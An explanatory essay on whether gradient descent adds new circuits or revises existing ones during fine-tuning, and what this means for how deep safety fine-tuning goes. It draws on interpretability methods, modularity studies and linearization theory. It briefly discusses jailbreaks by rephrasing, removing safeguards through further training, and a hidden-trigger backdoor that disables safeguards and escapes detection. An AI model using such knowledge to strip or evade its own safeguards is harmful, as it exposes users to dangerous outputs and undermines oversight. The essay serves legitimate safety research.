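# Does gradient descent add new circuits instead of revising old ones, and does that make safety fine-tuning shallow?

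## The claim and the background it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller dataset, usually in smaller steps. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it to make the assistant refuse or avoid harmful outputs, which is called safety fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning changes what a model outputs, but researchers disagree about what it changes inside the model. Much of the disagreement is about whether further training generally reworks the mechanisms a network already has or builds a small new one beside them.

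For example, xAI first trained its model Grok 4.20 on a very large body of data, then fine-tuned it to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's safety document for the model, reports that without safeguards it answered 91% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications), compared with a human baseline of 61%. The model refused almost all of several thousand harmful chat prompts when the safeguards were in place.

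These results don't show what happened to the model's knowledge of biology. Refusal training may have altered the ability itself, so that the model can no longer put a dangerous explanation together. Or the ability may be unchanged, and training may have added something that produces an apology instead. xAI also filters incoming requests, but the question here concerns the model's own internals. Developers already treat ability and refusal as separable when they test for danger. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the harmlessness training. We would expect a model without refusals to have the ability. It is harder to find out what refusal training does to that ability, and doing so requires some knowledge of what a network contains.

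### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use. Activations are the numbers that flow through the network as it processes a particular input, and they differ between prompts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations, and researchers study both.

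Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. That running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of efforts to reverse-engineer networks, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name to a later sentence about that person. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time, transform what they find there, and often retrieve facts. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

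h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. Every part adds its output to what was there before, so the final state is the original input plus the sum of all the contributions along the way.

A late contribution to the sum can, in principle, change the output from an explanation to a refusal while the earlier contributions remain in it. But later parts compute from the whole sum, so an early change can also affect everything downstream. The architecture therefore does not determine whether fine-tuning adds new circuits or revises old ones.

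A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as comparing two numbers. Circuits are researchers' descriptions of a network, and they are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. So researchers who report that a circuit survived fine-tuning have checked only the part of the mechanism they found.

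### How training changes the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. For a language model the usual loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is close to 1 the loss is close to 0; if p is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. At each step it computes the gradient, which tells for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

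θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The rule has no term for keeping or removing old abilities.

Pretraining applies this rule to an enormous body of text to produce a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on what developers do after pretraining, compares a base model with a fine-tuned one. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large base model names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about faith-based organisations, online gambling and plant breeders' rights. A fine-tuned model also names Bush, but stops after two sentences.

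Fine-tuning uses the same rule on different data, usually with a smaller learning rate η. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) say the rate is often ten to a thousand times smaller than the pretraining average. The weight update, written ΔW, is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before it. The dispute over shallow safety is mostly about what ΔW does.

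Developers have several ways to produce a safety update:

- In supervised fine-tuning they show the model harmful requests paired with good responses, often refusals, and train it to predict those responses token by token.
- In preference optimization they show it two responses to the same request and train it to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives direct preference optimization as the main one-stage version, which learns from the pairs without a separate scoring model.
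- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a reward model or another grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

A single model may go through more than one of these. For Grok 4.20, xAI used supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason about the refusal policy, and then reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests to sharpen the boundary between them. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities, also counts as safety fine-tuning when the knowledge is dangerous.

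Reinforcement learning usually comes with a restraint. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains in its account of the standard pipeline, developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before this stage. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to request x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, KL measures how far their output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets how much drift costs. This looks like a thumb on the scale for small additions, and to some extent it is. But the penalty applies to outputs on the prompts used in training. It does not directly restrict the weights, and a model could rearrange a good deal internally while its outputs on those prompts stayed close to the reference.

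### The argument in five steps

Jain and colleagues asked in 2023 whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only modulates the ones it has. They set out three things that might happen to an unwanted capability: training transforms it minimally, deletes it, or amplifies the use of another capability in its place. They call the minimal transformation a wrapper, a small learned step on top of a capability that stays intact. More generally, training could affect a network's mechanisms in four ways: addition (building a new one), amplification (using an old one more), revision (changing how an old one computes) and deletion. The network normally keeps its size, so an added mechanism is a new computation carried out by weights that were already there.

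The argument that safety fine-tuning is shallow then has four premises and a conclusion, the fifth step.

1. Training can lower a fine-tuning loss either by adding a small mechanism or by revising existing ones.
2. Gradient descent tends to add.
3. What it adds is narrow, in that it acts only on inputs resembling its training data, and loosely coupled, in that its removal hardly affects the rest of the network.
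4. Safety fine-tuning is a case of this.
5. So an input that misses the added mechanism, or training that removes it, brings the old behaviour back.

The first premise is that the loss on a refusal example depends only on the tokens the model outputs, so different internal changes can produce the same low loss. The model can detect that a request is harmful and raise the probability of "I'm sorry", or it can lose the chemistry knowledge it would need to comply, and then decline.

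The claim that gradient descent favours the detector needs more support. A toy example shows the reasoning. Suppose weight A links an existing signal for "this request is harmful" to the words of a refusal, while weight B helps recall chemistry. Suppose also that the loss on refusal examples falls by 0.5 per unit change in A and by 0.01 per unit change in B. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves A by 0.05 and B by 0.001. After enough steps, the model refuses reliably, and the loss and both slopes are near zero. B has barely moved, and further refusal training will hardly change it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a training rule could preserve old abilities without any bias towards doing so.

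"Adds" is slightly too strong a word. If pretraining has already produced a signal for harmful requests and a stock of polite refusals, fine-tuning adds only the link between them, and the change could equally be called amplification. This makes little difference to the worry about safety, because the model keeps its knowledge of chemistry under either description.

The mechanism would be narrow because the training data cover only some kinds of harmful request, and the loss contains nothing about the rest. It would be loosely coupled to the model's other abilities because they developed without it, so few of them should depend on it. Both properties are plausible but not guaranteed. For example, a detector that uses a very general notion of harm from pretraining might work far beyond the examples it was trained on.

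*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) argues that safety fine-tuning fits the pattern because supervised safety fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and unlearning all change the weights of the MLP layers only minimally. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reaches a similar position by looking at outputs. Models tend to word their refusals the same way whatever the request, and the paper infers that training instils refusal as a special case in a sparsely populated region of the model's output distribution, "easy to fit yet easy to overwrite". Some developers have moved away from flat refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5 (2025) to answer safe requests in full, to give only the harmless part of an answer to ambiguous ones, and to refuse the rest. A mechanism that produces all three outcomes almost certainly does more than trigger a stock apology, though it could still be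 separate from the model's other mechanisms.

The conclusion would explain two familiar failures. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The other is that further training can remove a model's safeguards. Neither failure proves the premises, because a safety mechanism deeply integrated into the network could also miss some inputs, and enough training can undo almost anything. The failures support the argument only if the old behaviour returns fully and with little effort.

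### The opposing view

On the opposing view, gradient descent has no bias towards new mechanisms. It changes whatever is easiest to change, and in a large pretrained network that will often be a mechanism already in use. In the toy case above, weight A had no other function. In a real network it might also contribute to medical caution, the voices of fictional characters, or the model's representation of what a polite person would say. Changing it would then affect all of these, and safety would become entangled with them, meaning that they would share weights or directions and none could change alone.

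There are reasons to expect such sharing. Barez and colleagues discuss the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features must overlap. If this hypothesis, still unconfirmed for large language models, is right, weights that serve only one function should be rare. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued that gradient descent leans towards general circuits, which would favour mechanisms that serve many inputs over a patch for a few. Fine-tuning on new tasks also often degrades earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from this problem. Purely additive fine-tuning would leave earlier abilities intact, so at least some fine-tuning must alter or override old mechanisms.

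The amount of training matters too. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which is related to the shallow-safety argument, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Lambert partly shares this intuition, describing much of the later training as drawing out abilities the base model already has, but he thinks the hypothesis is wrong for today's heavily trained models. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining, roughly 5%, and he expects the compute used after pretraining to keep growing. Findings about light fine-tuning may not apply to training on that scale. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also points out that many studies in which fine-tuning merely strengthened existing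 mechanisms used tasks the model already did well. In those cases, there was little to gain from adding a new circuit or rebuilding the existing one.

The two sides sometimes mean different things by "shallow". *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites one line of work in which safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, and another in which the directions in weight space that matter for safety cannot be cleanly separated from general capabilities. Both can be true, because a refusal could depend almost entirely on how the response begins and still rely on weights that the model uses for everything else. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, makes a similar distinction. It describes refusal as modular in the models researchers have tested, but treats the depth of safety as a whole as an open question.

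### What each view would mean for safety

If safety fine-tuning adds only a thin layer, a model's refusals are weak evidence of what it can do, and developers should judge its danger by its abilities without safeguards. Publishing a model's weights would also publish those abilities, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already notes that safeguards on such open-weight models are easier to remove. Safeguards could also be removed by accident. Jain and colleagues warned that a customer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could strip off its safety wrapper without intending to. Reliable protection would then have to come from elsewhere, such as keeping dangerous material out of pretraining or placing filters around the model. A thin layer would also have advantages, because researchers could hope to find, monitor and repair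 a separate mechanism, and it would reduce the model's usefulness only slightly.

If safety is entangled with a model's other abilities, training it away should damage those abilities too, which gives some protection. But ordinary updates could also unintentionally change how safe the model is, and a flaw in a small fine-tuning dataset could spread to unrelated behaviour. Engineers could not patch the safety mechanism by itself, because it would not be a separate part.

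The views therefore differ on what else changes in a model when its refusals disappear, which can be measured. If safety fine-tuning added only a thin layer, almost nothing else should change.

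## What makes a learned mechanism new, narrow or loosely coupled

Fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a network, so comparing the weights before and after doesn't show which mechanisms are new and which are old ones that became stronger. Researchers try to find out by removing parts of a model, copying parts from one model to another, or retraining it, and seeing how its behaviour changes.

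### Telling the four outcomes apart

The four things that training can do to a mechanism lead to different results under such interventions.

| Outcome | What training does | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Builds a computation that the base model lacked | Nothing in the base model does the same job, and removing the new part brings back the old behaviour |
| Amplification | Makes more use of an existing computation | The same components do the same job in both models, with a stronger effect on the output |
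| Revision | Changes how an existing computation works | The same components matter in both models, but they respond to different information or produce a different result |
| Deletion | Removes a computation | No intervention on the activations revives the ability, and relearning it takes as long as learning it the first time |

One ability can show several of these at once. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how the base model Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. After reading a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", the model has to complete "Box F contains the". A circuit of 72 attention heads got 66% of these questions right even when the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. The whole model did no better. Goat-7B, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, scored 82%,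 and its same 72 heads scored 73% on their own. That looks mostly like amplification, but a new search of Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 heads that roughly contained the old one, so training had also brought new parts into the circuit. Those extra heads already existed in the base model and may have had other functions there, in which case "revision" would describe them equally well.

Addition and amplification are hard to separate in real models too. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether base models and their fine-tuned versions could judge statements with and without a negation as true or false. A simple classifier reading the models' activations could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, including several base models whose own answers ignored the difference. Further training corrected those answers by getting the models to use information they already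 represented.

Narrowness and coupling each need a separate measurement. To measure narrowness, researchers can compare the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning on prompts increasingly unlike the fine-tuning data. If the mechanism is narrow, the difference soon disappears. To measure coupling, they can remove the mechanism and compare the damage to the behaviour it supports with the damage to the model's other behaviour.

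### What the four tests can show

Removing (ablating) a component shows whether the network needs it. Setting its output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so many studies instead replace it with its average output or its output on a different prompt. If performance collapses, the component was necessary, though it may only have passed on a result from elsewhere. If performance holds up, the component may still be able to do the task. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a small transformer in which the second layer's attention can solve a copying task but doesn't need to, because the first layer has already written the answer into the residual stream. Removing only the second layer's attention would change performance little, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that it lacked the ability.

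Swapping activations, or activation patching, shows whether a particular activation is enough to carry a behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a plain example. A researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the difference. To compare two models, researchers give both the same prompt and copy activations across. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time and measures the effect on

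log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is the response to prompt x that human annotators favoured and y⁻ is the other one.

Such swaps can locate a behaviour in a small subspace of a model's activations. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying one layer's activations along 16 directions from a fine-tuned model into its base model recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The weight update may still have been large, because changes to many weights in earlier layers could have produced the activations along those 16 directions.

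Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separated the two questions by copying weights as well as activations. They studied how models follow instructions such as answering in capital letters. Copying activations picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out mainly neurons in the early layers, with limited overlap. Removing a few of the heads badly hurt performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. The heads apparently gather and route a signal that training had written into earlier weights, so copying activations alone would have located the new mechanism in the wrong place.

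A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether information is present in a model's activations. It computes w · h + b from an activation vector h, where w and b are learned, and gives one answer if the result is positive and another if it is negative. A researcher might train one to predict whether a request is harmful. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. In Laubrock's study, probes separated human-written German texts from AI-written ones well, but when the models were asked which were which, their answers often ranked the texts backwards. Barez and colleagues also caution against drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. A failed probe is weak evidence that information was deleted, since it may survive in a form that no linear formula can extract.

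The relearning test measures how much of a lost ability remains. Researchers retrain the model and calculate

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn for the first time)

Savings near 1 mean the ability was almost intact, and savings near 0 mean the model had to start over. The fairest comparison is with a model that has similar general knowledge but never had the ability, because a model that knows a lot of chemistry will quickly learn a piece of chemistry it never had.

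Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built this kind of control from 576 invented facts. One copy of a small language model learned a fact, while another saw the same name and the same answer but never the link between them. Both then trained on new facts until the first copy had partly forgotten the old one. The first copy relearned the fact faster than the second learned it, and needed about 18% fewer updates than for facts it had never seen. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found similar savings in speech recognition models that switched from German to French. The models' accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% that shuffled audio would have given. They still relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had known only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English.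 Exchanging the earliest layers with those of a French-only model reduced this advantage the most, which suggests that the traces were in the early layers. Savings of 14% or 18% show that something remained, but they are much smaller than we would expect if the ability were intact and only suppressed.

An ability can also return without retraining. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, steered the activations of image classifiers after unlearning and largely restored their ability to recognize the removed category for most of 12 unlearning methods. We should therefore claim that an ability was deleted only after several attempts to recover it have failed, and even then another method might succeed.

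### Structural and functional modularity

A mechanism is more likely to be loosely coupled if the network around it is modular, but "modular" has two meanings. A network is structurally modular if its neurons form clusters, with strong weights within clusters and weak weights between them. It is functionally modular if separate parts do separate jobs. Neither kind of modularity guarantees the other, because two clusters could each do half of every job, and two jobs could use different weights but the same neurons.

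An early study of structural modularity, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), examined small image classifiers after pruning, a procedure that deletes the weakest connections, in this case 90% of them. An algorithm divided each network into four clusters X₁ to X₄, and the study scored the division by

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W is the total strength of the connections that leave a cluster, and vol is the total connection strength of all the neurons in it. A lower score means the clusters are more separate. The study compared each network with 320 copies of itself with the weights shuffled. All ten networks trained to classify clothing scored lower than every one of their shuffled copies, as did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits and one of the ten trained on small photographs. With dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training,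 the counts were ten for clothing, ten for digits and nine for photographs. Even so, the paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which replaced part of the 2020 paper, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) extended the test to large image classifiers and found that each was more clustered than nearly all its shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks for small photographs mostly failed the test unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) disabled clusters to test whether they had specific functions. Clusters were unusually important more often than random groups of neurons of the same size, but they weren't always more important on average. Clusters in the weights are therefore fairly weak evidence of separate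 functions.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, directly tested what a network's weights do. They trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask that switches each weight on or off, with a penalty for leaving weights on. If the mask is trained on one task alone, it keeps only the weights that task needs. They used these masks to test whether networks specialize (use different weights for different jobs) and whether they reuse weights (use the same ones when the same job comes up twice).

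In the test of specialization, the networks learned to add and to multiply two-digit numbers through the same inputs and outputs, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The weights used for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. In the test of reuse, the networks learned two additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. They learned two adders, although one would have been enough. In a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several time steps), keeping only the weights for a + b gave 100% accuracy on a + b and 1% on c + d, while removing those weights gave 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. The two additions were separated less fully in a plain feedforward network, where the same removal gave 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d.

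The researchers also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. They froze the weights that the network had used for earlier tasks. For new tasks, the network mostly used free weights and began to reuse the frozen ones only when the free ones ran out.

These results give some support to the argument about fine-tuning, since the networks readily built a second mechanism when they could have reused the first. But sharing depended more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks were. In a language model, all tasks use the same input and output tokens and the same residual stream, so safety training could well share weights with everything else. Freezing in the pixel experiment also ruled out revision, which ordinary fine-tuning allows.

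Both lines of work began with networks that are tiny by current standards. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied much larger ones in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% across domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The difference was largest for language and much smaller for social reasoning, where the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%.

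Large models seem to have functional modules, at least for domains this broad. How many they have depends partly on how finely researchers divide them. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) found a single programming module when it divided one model into 10 groups, but several when it used 20. These studies don't show whether refusal is a module or which training pressures produce modules.

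### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose fine-tuning only added the same vector b to the residual stream at every position, and this made every reply more cautious. In Llama-7B, b would consist of about 4,000 numbers, compared with roughly 7 billion weights. The mechanism would be new, and it would be loosely coupled because subtracting b restores the base model exactly, but it would not be narrow, because it affects every reply. A small weight update is therefore not evidence of a narrow effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers one way to detect such a change, which is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and translate the difference into the tokens it makes more likely.

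A hidden trigger is nearly the reverse. A model with one behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular phrase, and then its safeguards stop working. The mechanism is extremely narrow, yet all four tests could miss it. Removing or swapping components has no visible effect on prompts without the phrase, and nobody can train a probe for the trigger, or test how fast it returns, without knowing what to look for. A comparison that finds no difference between two models rules out a difference only on the prompts tested.

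Two functions can also share the same neurons and still be separable. Suppose that in a pair of neurons, activity along the direction (1, 1) signals refusal and activity along (1, −1) signals chemistry. The directions are at right angles, so deleting everything along (1, 1) removes the refusal signal and leaves the chemistry signal unchanged. Removing either neuron would damage both functions, so a researcher who worked neuron by neuron would call the functions entangled.

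Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in small recurrent networks that had learned several cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only task A and removing another harms only task B. A one-way result might only mean that task A is more fragile. In one type of network, removing groups of neurons gave a separation score of 0.00. Removing directions raised it to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles. The study also reports that grammar and meaning occupy separate directions in language models, but this is based on which sentences each set of directions groups together, and the study did not test what removing those directions would harm.

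Superposition makes clean separation harder because overlapping features can't all be at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is c, deleting one shortens a signal along the other to √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 99.5% at c = 0.1 and 87% at c = 0.5. So coupling varies in degree, and its measured strength depends on whether researchers remove neurons, directions or weights.

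### Three senses of "shallow"

People call safety training shallow when it affects only the first words of a reply, when its effects depend on few weights, or when a few steps of further training undo it. Each of these can occur without the others, so evidence for one does not establish the others.

- **Only the first words.** A refusal that depends on its opening words can still draw on weights throughout the network, and if their combined push is strong enough, overcoming it could take thousands of training steps. (Whether real refusals depend on their opening words in this way is a separate, empirical matter.)
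- **Only few weights.** A rule for one rare kind of request could sit in a handful of weights and shape the whole reply. Further training that never includes such requests gives those weights little reason to move, so the rule could survive for a long time. Training on exactly those requests might remove it quickly, which is why a count of steps means little without a description of the data.
- **Only few steps.** A single step of gradient descent can change every weight slightly and make the model more cautious from the first word of a reply to the last. One step in the opposite direction would undo it.

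Some writers also use "superficial" for changes that affect only the last stages of processing. Laubrock tested for this by joining a model's lower layers from one stage of training to its upper layers from another. In the two models that allowed the comparison, the weights responsible for the changed judgments of authorship were mostly in the lower layers, even though the models' representation of the text itself had changed little.

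## Why small weight updates leave most behaviour in place

Gradient descent has no term for keeping old abilities, yet fine-tuned models keep most of them. Part of the reason is that, in a single weight matrix, training on one input changes the output on another only to the extent that the two inputs overlap. This also suggests how a model could learn to refuse a request but still answer the same request in different words.

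### One linear layer

Take a layer that turns an input vector x into the output Wx, and suppose training should bring this output to a target t. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the output error e = Wx − t times the input that caused it. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by

ΔW = −η e xᵀ

and changes the output on any other input z by

ΔW z = −η e (x · z)

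The dot product x · z measures the overlap between the two inputs. If they are orthogonal, it is zero, and the output on z does not change.

With many training examples, every step adds multiples of the training inputs, so each row of ΔW is a combination of those inputs. Suppose gradient descent starts from W₀ and ends at weights W* that fit all the examples, and let W′ be any other weights that fit them. The difference D = W′ − W* gives zero on every training input, so it is at right angles to the whole update, and by Pythagoras's theorem

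‖W′ − W₀‖² = ‖W* − W₀‖² + ‖D‖²

Of all the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent has reached the one closest to where it started.

For example, suppose a linear model has weights (1, 1) and is trained to change its output on the input (1, 0) from 1 to 0. Any weights of the form (0, b) would produce that output. Gradient descent ends at (0, 1), because the second weight has no effect on the output for this input and so never changes.

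| Input | Overlap with the training input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the output measures a model's tendency to comply, and (1, 0) is a harmful request from the training data. A question about cooking might be (0, 1), and the model answers it as before. The harmful request in an unusual phrasing might be (0.2, 0.98). Like the cooking question, it has little overlap with the training request, so its output falls by only 17% and the model probably still complies.

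How much the model's representations of two phrasings overlap depends on the layers below. The derivation therefore shows that refusals extend to a new request to the extent that the model already represents it like the training requests. It doesn't show that refusals are narrow.

### Shared components, long training and Adam

Activations in language models tend to have a large component in common, so the overlap between two prompts is rarely zero. Suppose each request has a 1 in one coordinate that all requests share and a 1 in a coordinate of its own. Training that lowers the output on one harmful request by 1 then lowers the output on every other request by 0.5, including the harmless ones. Developers usually train on harmless requests as well, as xAI did for Grok 4.20. If n harmless requests must keep their old outputs, the solution closest to the original weights lowers the output on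 a request outside the training data by 1/(n + 2), which is 0.1 when n is eight. In this toy case, the examples that prevent needless refusals also make the training generalize less to new harmful requests, because they reduce the change on those requests as much as on new harmless ones.

A real fine-tuning dataset contains far more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so its activations can cover every direction. Training can then change the layer's output for any input, but it changes some directions faster than others. If s is the total squared length of the training inputs along a direction, each step multiplies the remaining error along it by (1 − ηs). With η = 0.01, a strong direction (s = 10) loses practically all its error in 100 steps, while a weak one (s = 0.1) keeps about 90%. After 10,000 steps, the weak direction has also lost practically all its error. Short training at a low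 learning rate therefore leaves much of the layer's behaviour in place, but longer training or a higher rate leaves less of it.

Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Both enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients and shrink those of weights with large ones. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) approximate the early stage of Adam with a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

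This can make a large difference. If the training input in the example were (1, 0.01), plain gradient descent would end near (−0.01, 0.99), and the output on (0, 1) would barely change. The sign rule would move both weights equally and end at (0, 0), so the output on (0, 1) would drop from 1 to 0. Adam is less extreme in practice because it averages gradients over many examples, so a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves little. However, the closest-solution result still does not hold for Adam.

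### From one layer to a whole network

In a deep network, changing an early layer alters the inputs of all the later ones, so the output is not a linear function of the weights. For small enough changes it is nearly linear:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is one of the network's output numbers and ∇f is its gradient with respect to all the weights. A step of gradient descent on input x then changes the output on z in proportion to

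K(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(z; θ₀)

This quantity, the neural tangent kernel, replaces x · z. Training on one input changes the output on another if both outputs depend on the same weights. The closest-solution result also holds as long as the gradients stay roughly constant during training.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, split a classifier's neural tangent kernel into two parts. The first is the overlap between the features entering the last layer, plus a constant for that layer's bias, which shifts the output equally on every input. The second comes from training the earlier layers. They also show that the features change in proportion to the model's initial error. A model that can already nearly do the task should therefore change little internally.

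Malladi and colleagues tested how well this theory describes real fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 of the tasks, a classifier built only from the kernel reached at least 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. On 8 tasks, fine-tuning also behaved as the theory requires, in that the gradients changed little and the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement. Half is a lenient threshold, because the rest of the improvement could come from effects outside the theory.

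The approximation worked best when the researchers phrased the task as a natural gap in a text, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a film review. It did badly at sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon. With 64 examples per label, the kernel scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a task unlike anything in pretraining forces the model to adapt more. The kernel could sort news by topic, but the best fine-tuning runs with Adam used a higher learning rate and left the linear regime.

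*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses properties of the kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. The theory could well apply to refusal training, since base models have been trained on many polite refusals. But results from short classification tasks are weak evidence about the long, repeated safety training of a commercial model.

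### How many weights change

If fine-tuning added a small circuit and left everything else alone, we might expect most weights to stay the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two of the training methods, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same models, with equal or better scores.

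The share of weights that changed depended more on the training data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while direct preference optimization on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty had almost no effect on this share. Refusals written by people or by another model are usually unfamiliar text to a base model, so supervised safety training probably changes most weights at least a little.

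Rounding inflates these counts of unchanged weights. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a step smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding in this format. A weight of 0.5 would have to move by about 0.002, whereas a typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003. Small steps add up only if the software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a more precise format and found that the models performed identically, but none of the weights stayed unchanged.

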